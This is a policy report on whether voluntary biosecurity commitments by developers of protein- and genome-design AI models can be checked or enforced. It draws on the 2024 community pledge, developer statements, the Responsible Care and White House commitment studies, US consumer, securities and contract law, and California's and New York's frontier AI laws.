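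In March 2026, CEPI and the World Health Organization's African office held a workshop in Nairobi on AI tools for pandemic preparedness. According to Carter and Olsen, participants wanted decisions about who counts as legitimate to reflect local circumstances and to be overseen by representative and transparent bodies. This is in tension with the demand for clear criteria. Outsiders can check whether a host followed a fixed rule, but such a rule may exclude an honest applicant with unusual paperwork. A host could publish its rules, allow exceptions and record the reason for each exception so that an oversight body could review them later.

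### What outsiders can check about the developer

Outsiders can most easily check the wording of a licence. Public code repositories usually keep a dated history of each file, so anyone can compare the current licence with earlier versions. Biohub could hardly have relicensed the ESM models in secret, since users need to know which terms apply. Changes to a policy on a website are harder to track. Biohub's acceptable use policy shows the date of its last update, but a reader needs a saved copy of the old version to find out what changed.

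A published dataset lets outsiders check what a developer left out. Arc has published Evo 2's training data, so other scientists can search it for the viruses that Arc promised to exclude. They still have to trust that Arc trained the model on exactly that data, because repeating the training would be very expensive. The check also covers only the model as Arc released it. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) points out that further training can partly undo a data exclusion. If a developer publishes the weights without the data, outsiders can test how the model performs but can't read the list of training sequences from the weights.

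A user of a hosted model can see when its filters refuse a request, but not whether anybody reads the logs or how many applications for wider access succeed. Systematic testing could reveal more, but Biohub's policy forbids users from probing its safeguards for any purpose that could enable misuse or harm. A researcher who wanted to publish a weakness might reasonably fear breaking that rule. Biohub could permit such tests under agreed conditions, or publish yearly counts of requests, refusals and suspensions without naming users.

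Outsiders can see almost nothing of a developer's internal models or its dealings with private customers. A developer could keep dangerous viral data out of every model it releases but include it in one that only its staff use. It could also exempt a paying customer from a ban through a confidential contract, without changing the public licence. In the exit-cost condition, d, the chance that a change is noticed, is close to 1 for a change to a public licence but may be close to 0 for a private exemption. An insider would have to report such a breach, perhaps under the reporting duty in the 2024 commitments on protein design.

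A funder could detect breaches more easily if its grant included the right to inspect the developer's training records and customer contracts. An independent auditor could carry out the inspection and report only whether the developer had kept to its limits, which would protect trade secrets and users' research. The grant would also need a repayment clause, because detection alone does the developer little harm.

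## Signed community commitments

Since March 2024, many scientists who build protein-design models have signed Responsible AI x Biodesign's *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024), a public statement containing ten voluntary commitments on AI for protein design. These commitments are looser than inspections and repayment clauses. Signatories make promises only about their own conduct, so the statement affects people who download their models only through what signatories decide to release.

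### From a summit in Seattle to 186 signatures

The statement grew out of a summit that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held in Seattle on 25 October 2023. Academics met companies, philanthropic funders and government bodies, including the White House science office, according to the institute's *Results from our summit on responsible AI* (2023). After the summit, the institute planned voluntary guidelines that might, for example, require researchers to report worrying practices. Ian Haydon, the institute's head of communications, who helped write the statement, told GeekWire (2024) that the organisers had modelled the summit on Asilomar, the 1975 conference where biologists drew up safety guidelines for recombinant DNA.

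Government regulation was also approaching. The White House issued its executive order on AI a few days after the summit. In January 2024, David Baker, who directs the institute, and George Church, a geneticist at Harvard, warned in *Protein design meets biosecurity* that overly restrictive AI rules could hold the field back. *Over 150 scientists commit to ensure AI safety in synthetic biology research*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggested that the pledge might reassure the public and forestall "onerous regulations".

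The organisers launched the statement on 8 March 2024 at a protein-design conference in Boston. It had more than 90 signatures that day, according to *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (Boyle, 2024). A week later, *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (Rosetta Commons, 2024) reported that 154 scientists from 28 countries had signed. The total later passed 170 and reached 186 by 24 April 2025.

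These counts may not be comparable, because the organisers keep one list of signatories, who must be active developers of AI for predicting or designing biological molecules, and another of supporters, which anyone can join. Rosetta Commons, a consortium of laboratories that develop protein-design software, included the computer scientist Yann LeCun in its count of 154 signers, but the official site lists him as a supporter.

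Google DeepMind's researchers were not among the early signatories. When GeekWire asked about this, a spokesperson pointed to Google's own AI principles and to the experts it had consulted before releasing AlphaFold. By April 2025, Lucy Colwell and Vinicius Zambaldi of Google DeepMind had signed, but Pushmeet Kohli, who heads its science work, had not.

### Scientists sign for themselves

Signing the statement does not imply endorsement by the signatory's institution, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* (2024). The signatures of Neil Thomas of EvolutionaryScale, Patrick Hsu of Arc and Ali Madani of Profluent did not commit those organisations to anything. If a signatory changes jobs, the pledge still applies to them but not to their old employer, which keeps the model. Similarly, Biohub did not take on a pledge when the ESM models moved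 there.

The head of a university laboratory can usually decide whether to release its software, so a personal promise from them covers most of the important decisions. A company employee may not have that power. If managers want to publish a model without testing it, an employee who has signed can object, resign or report them, but probably can't stop the release.

Companies can still benefit from their employees' signatures. The drug company Generate:Biomedicines did not sign the statement. Its *Responsible Use of AI* (2026), published on its investor site, accurately mentions that several of its senior staff are "individual signatories", which may reassure investors.

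### The ten commitments

The statement suggests ways to carry out each commitment, but signatories can choose other methods and act in ways "appropriate for them". The table paraphrases the commitments and assesses whether an outsider could tell if a signatory had kept them.

| | What signatories promise | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | To do research that benefits society and refrain from research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse | No. People can disagree about what is likely to cause overall harm |
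| 2 | To support responses to outbreaks and other emergencies | Hardly. Almost any support would count |
| 3 | To buy synthetic DNA only from providers that demonstrate industry-standard screening | Yes, with access to purchase records |
| 4 | To support better DNA screening | Partly. Published work is visible, but there is no minimum contribution |
| 5 | To keep evaluating their software and seek to identify and mitigate all meaningful risks | Partly. A published evaluation is visible, but there is no standard test or threshold |
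| 6 | To support better ways of evaluating software | Partly, as with better DNA screening |
| 7 | To review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | Partly. Outsiders may know that a meeting took place, but there is no set frequency |
| 8 | To report concerning research practices | No. Outsiders don't know what a signatory saw and failed to report |
| 9 | To communicate the benefits and risks of their research | Mostly, from papers and release notes |
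| 10 | To revise the commitments as needed and share them with newcomers | Partly. A revision would be public, but there is no deadline for one |

The promise about DNA suppliers is the most specific. Laboratories order the DNA that encodes their designs, so an auditor could compare their invoices with a list of manufacturers that screen orders. The statement suggests such a list but doesn't include one, and it doesn't define "industry-standard".

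It is also an easy promise to keep. Many of the largest manufacturers already screen orders voluntarily (Quartz, 2026), so a laboratory that used one of them had nothing to change. In the exit-cost condition, G is close to zero for such a laboratory, with or without a signature. Some manufacturers now think voluntary screening is too weak. In The Scientist's *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system*, one of them asked for national standards and "real consequences" for companies that don't screen. Executives of two DNA manufacturers were among the signatories of an open letter to Congress with a similar aim (Quartz, June 2026).

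The promise to evaluate software matters more for biosecurity limits, because a signatory who finds a serious risk might withhold a model. It is suggested that signatories test a model before release, resolve any meaningful risks and limit the release if some can't be resolved. But each signatory decides which risks are meaningful. Under the accompanying principles, openness is also the starting point, and security should not be used as "an unjustified excuse to limit open science". A signatory could therefore face criticism under the same statement for withholding a model or for publishing it too quickly.

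The commitment to communicate risks is the easiest one for outsiders to check. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, an online database last updated in July 2025, records which developers have acknowledged the risk of misuse, consulted experts or run evaluations. Comparing its entries with the list of signatories would show which signatories had discussed the risks publicly, though a developer can do that without changing its model.

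### What has happened since the launch

The organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce the commitments. The statement includes a promise that the community will continuously re-evaluate how its members carry out the commitments, but it doesn't appoint anyone to do this or to review compliance, and it doesn't set out grounds for removing a signatory. The organisers could presumably delete a name from their website, but signatories can't know in advance what conduct would lead to that.

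Funders of biology wrote a more demanding document at about the same time. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) lists ways to check on research, including laboratory inspections, periodic reviews of research plans and audits of procedures. Funders can choose among these options, but the list at least describes what a check would involve.

Most of the follow-up to the protein-design statement has been discussion. Rosetta Commons hosted a biosecurity roundtable in August 2024 and a workshop in Copenhagen that November, where it also began a survey of its members. Curtis, Johnson and colleagues drew on all three in a submission to the US government, *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2024). They found no common method for assessing the risk of biological models, and knew of no developer that had decided in advance what result would require a safeguard. Some survey respondents described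 checking individual proteins when asked how they had carried out biosecurity evaluations, but none described assessing a model. Many respondents may have been users rather than developers, so the survey can't show that signatories had neglected their promise.

Curtis and colleagues knew of four teams that had assessed or reduced the risks of their models. Arc had removed certain viruses from the training data for Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2. EvolutionaryScale had filtered the data for the downloadable ESM3 and measured the effect on the model's performance. Google DeepMind had consulted outside experts about AlphaFold 3. A team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had counted the human and mammalian viruses in the training data of its virus model and asked independent experts to consider the model's effects before release.

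Only Arc and EvolutionaryScale clearly had signatories on their staff. Google DeepMind's researchers were absent at the launch, and none of the Wisconsin paper's three authors was on the April 2025 list. The four cases therefore don't suggest that signing made the difference, although signatories and non-signatories may have been responding to the same expectations in their field.

In January 2025, Rosetta Commons and CEPI, with partners including the funder Sentinel Bio, held a one-day workshop in Washington for scientists and policymakers. One of the four sessions was about putting the commitments into practice, according to Rosetta Commons' *Bridging Science and Policy* (2025). *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025), published that June, focuses its recommendations on three areas: DNA screening that can catch AI-designed sequences, assessing the risks and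 benefits of design tools, and regular contact between scientists and policymakers. Checking whether signatories keep their promises is not one of them. The organisers do not appear to have published a review of compliance or a revised statement in 2026.

Work on DNA screening has produced the clearest results. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, both signatories, worked with screening specialists on the software improvements that preceded the October 2025 study in *Science*. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, describes the process. The commitment on better screening calls for exactly this work, but the pledge can't have started it, because Microsoft's researchers noticed the weakness in screening months before anyone signed, while preparing for a 2023 biosecurity summit (AIChE, *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps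 in Biosecurity*, 2025).

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

American chemical manufacturers tried a pledge without penalties much earlier. Their trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to run programmes to reduce pollution but let them set their own targets. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

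King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested two theories about such programmes. The optimistic theory is that companies improve because their peers shame laggards, share good methods and gradually change what counts as normal. The pessimistic theory is that heavy polluters join to look like everyone else, and then do little.

Their data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They took emissions from a federal register of toxic releases and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. For each facility they then calculated:

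relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for its size and sector

A positive figure meant that the facility polluted more than comparable ones. To find out whether membership helped, they estimated an equation for each year's improvement:

improvement = β′x + δ × membership + ε

Here x stands for other factors that might matter, such as a company's size, visibility and existing pollution. Their estimated effects are β′, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. If Responsible Care made its members improve faster, δ should be positive. King and Lenox also ran a version that gave each company or facility its own baseline, so that lasting differences between them could not distort the result.

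The study found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. Companies that polluted more than expected for their sector were also more likely to belong. Both results favour the pessimistic theory, though membership may have had benefits that the study could not measure. The codes also covered accident preparedness, which emissions data don't measure. Members may also have passed better practices on to their suppliers and customers, which would have narrowed the gap between members and non-members.

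The association later tightened the programme. It replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, an industry representative told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King observed in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programmes tend to rely on pressure from regulators or campaigners and often use outside inspectors.

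Regular contact evidently did not put enough pressure on chemical companies, although their association was fairly small, with about 180 member firms, and held thousands of meetings a year at which leading companies could press the laggards. Protein designers also know one another and review one another's work. The main difference is that they publish much of it, so colleagues can examine a released model and the paper that describes it. The findings on Responsible Care are therefore most relevant to promises that colleagues can't observe, such as careful internal testing and reporting bad practice. For those promises, protein design is worse off in one respect, because it has no compulsory public register like the one King and Lenox used.

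### The White House commitments on AI

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 large AI companies signed eight voluntary commitments with the White House, including one to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the companies had documented what they did.

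Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, which gave 480 combinations of company and indicator. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had kept that promise, and 0 otherwise. They ignored leaks and press reports, so companies could control their scores by choosing what to publish.

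The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret, and only one of the eight commitments required them to report anything publicly. Some of the companies hardly develop models, so a commitment on model weights barely applied to them. The study measures how much of the promised conduct outsiders could confirm. It didn't compare conduct before and after signing, or signatories with other companies, so it doesn't measure how much the promises changed what companies did.

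Wang and colleagues attributed the weak results partly to the commitments being vague and unmonitored. They recommended that companies report what they have done on each commitment, for example six months after signing. The protein-design statement is also vague and unmonitored. Its signatories could report on their commitments with little effort by adding a short section to the paper that accompanies each new tool.

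We can infer little from these scores about academic scientists, who publish more of their methods than companies do and have fewer trade secrets to protect. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body where AI developers discuss safety. Peers in the forum may have encouraged them to do more or to document it better. But they are also among the largest and most closely watched companies in the field, which could by itself explain their scores.

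### Enforcement by colleagues

Defenders of signed norms expect them to work through professional relationships rather than the courts. Scientists depend on colleagues to review their papers and grant applications, recommend them for jobs and collaborate with them. A statement gives those colleagues an agreed standard to cite. Haydon called implementation "the next and most important step" and expected researchers to work on it with funders, publishers and policymakers. The Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science* calls the promises on DNA suppliers and on reporting "obligations", though nobody enforces them.

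Journals have the most direct power to enforce these commitments. The statement suggests that they could require authors to use DNA manufacturers that screen orders, and an editor could ask for proof before accepting a paper. Journals could also ask for a risk assessment of any new model. But developers often put a model online before a journal has reviewed the paper, so a rejection may come too late. Hiring decisions take even longer to have an effect. A department might turn down a candidate with a reputation for recklessness, but a company that wants the candidate's skills might still hire them.

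The organisers modelled the protein-design statement on Asilomar. In 1976, after Asilomar, the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines on recombinant DNA that its grant recipients had to follow, so a laboratory that ignored them risked its funding. No funder enforces the protein-design statement, which relies on pressure from colleagues.

Some evidence suggests that pressure from colleagues can move even a large company, but in the case of AlphaFold 3 they were demanding more openness. *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in 2024 without the model's code. After scientists protested in an open letter, a Google DeepMind employee announced that the company would release the weights within six months. Curtis and colleagues report that the episode made researchers doubt the original reasons for withholding them. The letter may not have caused the change, but the protest suggests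 that openness is the norm protein designers are most ready to defend.

In their survey, roughly half of the respondents had seen at least one published article whose safety or security implications worried them. They disagreed widely about whether such concerns ever justify restricting a design tool, and most did not believe the reasons developers had given for doing so. A signatory who releases a model without testing it will therefore probably lose little standing among people who think such tests are mostly a pretext for secrecy.

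Better evidence would come from comparing signatories with similar scientists who didn't sign, before and after March 2024. If signing changed conduct, risk assessments in papers and safeguards on models should have increased more among signatories. The comparison would have to account for existing concern about biosecurity, which probably made people more likely to sign. It could also underestimate the effect if the statement influenced people who never signed, a problem King and Lenox also faced.

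Safeguards are so rare that the effect of signing would be hard to measure. If signatories had built 50 of the biological models in Epoch's database, we would expect fewer than one to have a documented safeguard at the overall rate of 1.4%. Even if signing made no difference, there would be about a 3% chance of finding three or more, so a researcher would need at least three to suspect an effect and many more models to estimate its size. Risk statements in papers are more common and easier to count, but they require less of a developer.

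A few well-documented cases could be more persuasive than such a count. A journal might reject a paper because its authors had not assessed their model, or a signatory might delay a popular tool and cite the pledge as the reason, even though this hurt their career. Colleagues might stop working with someone who had broken the pledge. If the norm works as its defenders believe, cases like these should eventually become public, although some would stay hidden because peer review and hiring are confidential.

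## Public statements and the law on broken promises

The 2024 signatures bound individual scientists, so an institution that wants to bind itself has to make its own statement, as several developers of biological models have done. These statements mix reports of what the developer did for one model, descriptions of its current practices and promises about later models. Only the promises can commit a developer, because a report stays true whatever the developer does next, and a developer can change its current practices without breaking its word. However, false reports are generally easier to address under US law than abandoned promises.

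### Four developers' statements

EvolutionaryScale began each of the four tenets of its Responsible Development Framework with "We will". The firmest is the promise to "proactively and rigorously evaluate" the risk of its models before public deployment, because it sets a deadline. But the tenets don't specify a test, or a result that would stop a release. The company could have found a serious risk, added a weak precaution, released the model and still claimed to have kept its promise.

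The developers, who are now at Biohub, also promised to "continue to develop and release open models" in the announcement that introduced the framework. They did not explain which promise would take priority if an open release looked dangerous. According to *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a virus model, they filtered the data for the downloadable ESM3 to remove viral sequences and select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law controls most strictly. The tenets do not commit them to using the same filter for later models.

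Google DeepMind's statement *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* mostly describes past actions, which Griffin, Howard and colleagues listed under the words "we did the following". They had assessed the model's risks, had an internal safety council review the assessment, and consulted more than 50 experts in fields from virology to national security. They also compared the model with existing resources, such as a public database that already contains protein structures from viruses. They concluded that the model did not materially increase risk compared with other available structure prediction tools.

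Griffin and colleagues made only modest promises, saying they would "start our exploration" of filtering by blocking a small number of viral proteins on the AlphaFold server and that they hoped to share lessons with others. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the server did block some viral proteins. But Griffin and colleagues called this a trial and did not promise to continue it for any length of time.

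Arc's statement of its best-known limit also reports something already done. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues wrote that they had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi) from the training data. They then tested whether the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 predicted these viruses' sequences poorly, and its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with the mutations' measured effects. When the team tried to make it produce proteins from dangerous human viruses, the results were close to random.

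Arc Institute's announcement described the exclusion more broadly than the paper, which mentions excluding only viruses. The announcement said it covered "pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms", which would include bacteria. However, the paper also describes an experiment in which Evo 2 continued the genome of *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium that causes a sexually transmitted infection. This bacterium is an unlikely weapon, but the experiment suggests that the exclusion did not cover every human pathogen.

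A year later, Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) used the narrower description, "eukaryotic viruses". It also said that future models would need more safety work as they became more capable, but it contained no promise about their training data. Arc could train its next model on these viruses without contradicting the paper or either announcement.

Biohub describes its safety practice in the present tense. According to Biohub's *ESM Cambrian*, revised on 2 September 2026, Biohub's safety team "assesses" models before release and "develops mitigations where necessary". Biohub's *ESMC-6B-hf*, the page from which users download the model, adds that Biohub tested how much ESMC could help with particular tasks relevant to misuse. If Biohub closed its safety team next year, it could correct these pages by deleting a few sentences. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian*, the original company's page about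 the same models, now has Biohub's safety paragraph too.

| Developer | What it did | What it does now | What it promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvolutionaryScale | Filtered training data for the downloadable ESM3 | Shares models and code | To evaluate models before public deployment, take precautions, communicate risks and keep governments informed |
| Google DeepMind | Assessed AlphaFold 3 and consulted more than 50 experts | Monitors how people use AlphaFold | To begin a trial of filtering on its server |
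| Arc | Excluded viruses of eukaryotes from Evo 2 and tested the effect | Works on model safety | Nothing specific about future training data |
| Biohub | Tested ESMC for help with misuse | Assesses models before release and filters its own platform | Nothing specific about future models |

### Deception under the Federal Trade Commission Act

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who interpret it reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. The FTC presumes that claims about safety matter to those decisions.

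A false report fits this test well. Suppose a company announces that it left every human virus out of a model's training data, when it left out only half of them. The claim is false when the company makes it, and anyone with the dataset can show this from the data. A drug company that chose the model to avoid handling dangerous sequences could reasonably say that the announcement misled it.

A broken promise is harder to treat as deception. A company that never meant to keep its promise has deceived people, but one that changes its mind two years later may have been honest at the time. The FTC has still acted against companies that broke promises about privacy. In 2004, it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to rent out customers' personal information, then rewrote its policy and rented out information it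 had collected under the old one.

When the online toy shop Toysmart failed in 2000, it offered its customers' details for sale, despite having promised never to share them. The FTC brought a case against Toysmart and agreed to a settlement that would have allowed a sale only to a buyer in a related business that accepted the same privacy promise. Toysmart eventually destroyed the customer list. A promise can therefore restrict what happens to a company's assets after the company stops trading.

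In both cases, customers had given something of value while the old promise was in force. A developer that drops a data exclusion from its next model takes nothing from the people who downloaded the last one. If the developer corrects its website before the new release, the FTC would struggle to find a customer who was misled. The developer would face greater legal risk if it left the old promise online while releasing models that broke it.

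Investigators would also need the original wording. The *Biosecurity Statements Repository* keeps the exact text of developers' statements, which could help if a developer later edited its website.

The FTC Act mostly covers organisations that operate for their own or their members' profit. Arc is a non-profit, and Biohub is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *Gunderson Client EvolutionaryScale Team Joins Biohub in Strategic Transaction* (2025). Section 5 therefore probably applies to Google but not to Arc or Biohub. State attorneys general can act against charities that mislead donors, but the biosecurity statement would have to have mattered to a donor.

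Only the FTC can enforce Section 5, so a scientist or a rival developer can't sue under it. A first case over a misleading statement usually ends with a 20-year order, and the company faces fines if it breaks the order. Such an order would bind a developer much more tightly than its original promise did, but the FTC can impose one only after finding a violation or reaching a settlement.

### What investors could claim

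Investors can sue a company that misled them about something important when they bought or sold its shares. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, they must show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a false or misleading statement, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. The rule also covers private companies such as EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million in its first funding round, according to Maginative's *EvolutionaryScale Emerges from Stealth with ESM3*. If the company had falsely told those investors that it had tested ESM3 for misuse, they might have had a claim.

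Courts often dismiss claims over vague statements, because a sensible investor would not rely on them. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York rejected a claim based on an insurer's general statements about its integrity and regulatory compliance. Generate:Biomedicines says on its investor site that it is "committed to the responsible stewardship" of AI and continually assesses best practices. An investor would find it very difficult to prove either statement false.

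More specific safety claims can lead to liability. Massey Energy, an American coal company, had told investors that it put safety first and cited its accident rates. In 2010, an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners, and Massey's share price fell. Investors sued over the safety claims. A federal court let the case proceed in 2012, and the parties settled for $265 million.

The Massey investors lost money because of a disaster, but if a developer drops a biosecurity limit, its shares may rise because the new model is more useful or cheaper to build. Investors would then have no loss to recover, and would probably sue only if a public scandal or an accident followed, possibly years later. So securities law gives a company a reason to describe its safety work accurately, but much less reason to keep a limit that customers dislike. Arc and Biohub have no shareholders, so it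 gives them no reason to do either.

### Patent pledges and reliance

Promissory estoppel comes closer to enforcing a promise as a promise. It can make a promise binding even if nobody signed a contract or paid for it. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, sets out the requirements:

1. Somebody made a promise.
2. They should reasonably have expected it to lead others to act, or to hold back from acting.
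3. It did so.
4. Enforcing the promise is the only way to avoid injustice.

A court can limit the remedy, for instance to the money the person spent because of the promise. Arc's data exclusion does not meet the first requirement, a promise, because Arc only reported what it had done. EvolutionaryScale's tenets do contain promises, but many courts also require a promise to be clear and definite, and a promise to take "precautionary guardrails" might not be.

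The law professor Jorge Contreras studied a similar kind of public promise in *Patent Pledges* (2015). Patent owners sometimes announce that they will not enforce certain patents, or will license them on fair terms. Tesla, for example, announced in 2014 that it would not sue anyone who used its patented technology in good faith. If another carmaker builds a factory around a Tesla design and Tesla then sues, the carmaker can answer that it spent the money because of Tesla's promise.

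Reliance is harder to prove when a promise is addressed to everyone. The carmaker might have chosen the design for other reasons, or its engineers might never have read the pledge. In a second article, *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (2015), Contreras argued that courts should presume that the market as a whole relied on a public patent pledge, unless the patent owner shows otherwise. He borrowed the idea from securities law, where courts presume that people who buy shares on a public exchange rely on the company's public statements, because the share price reflects them. Courts have not generally adopted his proposal for patent pledges.

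Patent owners can make reliance easier to prove through their wording. In 2013, Google pledged not to sue over the use of certain patents in open-source software unless it was attacked first. It declared the pledge legally binding and irrevocable apart from that exception, and promised to make any buyer of the patents honour it. Google DeepMind's statement on AlphaFold 3 has no comparable language. Google knew how to write a binding promise and faced no apparent legal obstacle to using similar wording for a biosecurity limit.

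### Who relies on a biosecurity pledge?

A patent pledge invites people to do something that would otherwise be risky, whereas a biosecurity pledge mainly protects people who do nothing in response to it. People who might one day catch an engineered virus may have a great deal to lose if Arc changes the policy that left viruses out of Evo 2, but they have not changed their plans in reliance on it.

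Users are easier to identify. Arc counted over 100,000 downloads of its Evo 2 models from Hugging Face in the first year. But most people who downloaded the models presumably wanted them for their abilities rather than their limits, and they would keep their copies if Arc trained a less restricted successor.

Other developers pay attention to these limits too. *Protein Set Transformer* cites the restrictions on AlphaFold 3, Evo and ESM3 before assessing its own model's risks, but it bases that assessment on the model's own features, such as the low share of viruses in its training data that infect humans (0.2%). Its developers would have a better claim to reliance if they had withheld their model because a rival had promised to withhold its own. Even then, they would have to show that the rival should have expected its promise to have that effect.

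A government might also hold back from regulating a field because developers in it have promised to restrain themselves. The government would find it very hard to persuade a court that injustice could be avoided only by enforcing the promise, because it could still pass a law.

Contreras's presumption would not solve this problem. It helps when many people have probably acted on a promise but can't easily prove it. It is unclear whether anyone has acted on most biosecurity pledges, and a court would still need a claimant who had lost something.

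People who gave the developer something because it promised a specific limit would have the strongest claims. Suppose a developer publicly promises to use viral sequence data only in models whose weights it keeps private. Relying on that promise, a laboratory spends $300,000 sequencing bat viruses and shares the data with the developer. If the developer then announces that it will publish the weights of a model trained on the data, the laboratory has a plausible claim. It could ask a court to block the release or, if the weights were already public, to award it the $300,000.

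A funder could have a similar claim if it awarded a grant because of a published limit. Both the funder and the laboratory would be safer with a written contract, because they would not have to prove that they relied on the promise. Promissory estoppel is most useful to parties that did not think to ask for a contract. A developer that wants its public pledge to be binding could name the people it expects to rely on it, describe what it expects them to do, and state how long the pledge will last.

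### Whether public benefit status helps

EvolutionaryScale called itself a public benefit company, which is a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider more than its shareholders' returns. Delaware, where many American companies incorporate, requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its founding certificate.

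Public benefit corporation status lets directors turn down profit for the sake of safety, but it rarely forces them to. EvolutionaryScale said its mission was to develop AI to understand biology for the benefit of health and society through "open, safe, and responsible research". Its directors could cite "safe" to justify withholding a model or "open" to justify publishing it. Delaware courts would generally accept either decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and chose as a reasonable person could.

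The people whom a dangerous model might harm can't sue to enforce the balancing duty. Delaware law reserves that claim for shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. Directors owe no duty to outsiders merely because those outsiders have an interest in the public benefit. In a young company, the shareholders who can meet the 2% threshold are mostly founders, employees and venture capital funds, who may gain from a wider release. Delaware also requires the company to report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but the company need not publish the report unless its own rules require it.

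A company could make fuller use of the status by writing a specific limit into its certificate of incorporation, such as a ban on releasing models trained on listed pathogens without an outside review. The directors would then need a shareholder vote to remove the limit, rather than just an edit to a web page. A vote takes time and gives objectors a chance to speak. EvolutionaryScale's published tenets were not in themselves a restriction of this kind.

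The status also stays with the company when its staff leave. In November 2025, EvolutionaryScale's team joined Biohub, a charity with no shareholders to bring such a claim. A state attorney general can usually act if a charity abandons its charitable purpose, but Biohub's purpose is medical research, and releasing a powerful protein model would probably serve it.

### The California and New York laws on safety frameworks

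Some critics of voluntary promises want laws to supplement them. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) described the 2024 group pledge as a crucial first step but called such commitments "necessary but insufficient". California and New York have since passed laws that hold certain AI developers accountable for their published safety plans.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they have followed the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

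The developer writes its own framework and can change it, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. In the exit-cost condition, the act raises d, the chance that somebody notices a change, and creates a legal loss, L, for a developer that ignores its current framework. It creates almost no legal loss for a developer that openly weakens its framework and explains why, so the remaining deterrent in that case is the reputational loss, R.

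Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, defends such flexibility in its policy proposal *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, arguing that safety practices are still at an early stage. But a duty to follow a framework binds a company only to what the framework says. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 AI companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other industries, because new laws were beginning to rely on these documents and it was unclear what they committed the companies to do.

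New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's law, requiring developers to publish a framework and penalising false statements. It is stricter in some respects, since developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

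Neither law is likely to cover today's specialised biological models. A frontier model must have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, counting later fine-tuning by the same developer. The two protein models fall far short:

10²⁶ ÷ (1.07 × 10²⁴) ≈ 93 for ESM3

10²⁶ ÷ (2.37 × 10²³) ≈ 422 for ESMC 6B

ESM3 therefore used about 1.1% of the threshold and ESMC 6B about 0.24%. The table adds Evo 2 and xTrimo, another large protein model, using estimates from Brixi and colleagues. It compares all four models with the 10²³ operations specified in the revoked 2023 executive order.

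| Model | Training operations | Threshold in SB 53 and RAISE ÷ model | Model ÷ 2023 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 40B | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | 44 | 22.5 |
| ESM3 98B | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 93 | 10.7 |
| xTrimo Large | 6.00 × 10²³ | 167 | 6.0 |
| ESMC 6B | 2.37 × 10²³ | 422 | 2.4 |

The gap could close. Evo 2 used about 179 times as much computation as the first Evo, and another increase of that size would take its successor to roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations. But newer models don't always use more computation. ESMC 6B used less than a quarter as much as ESM3.

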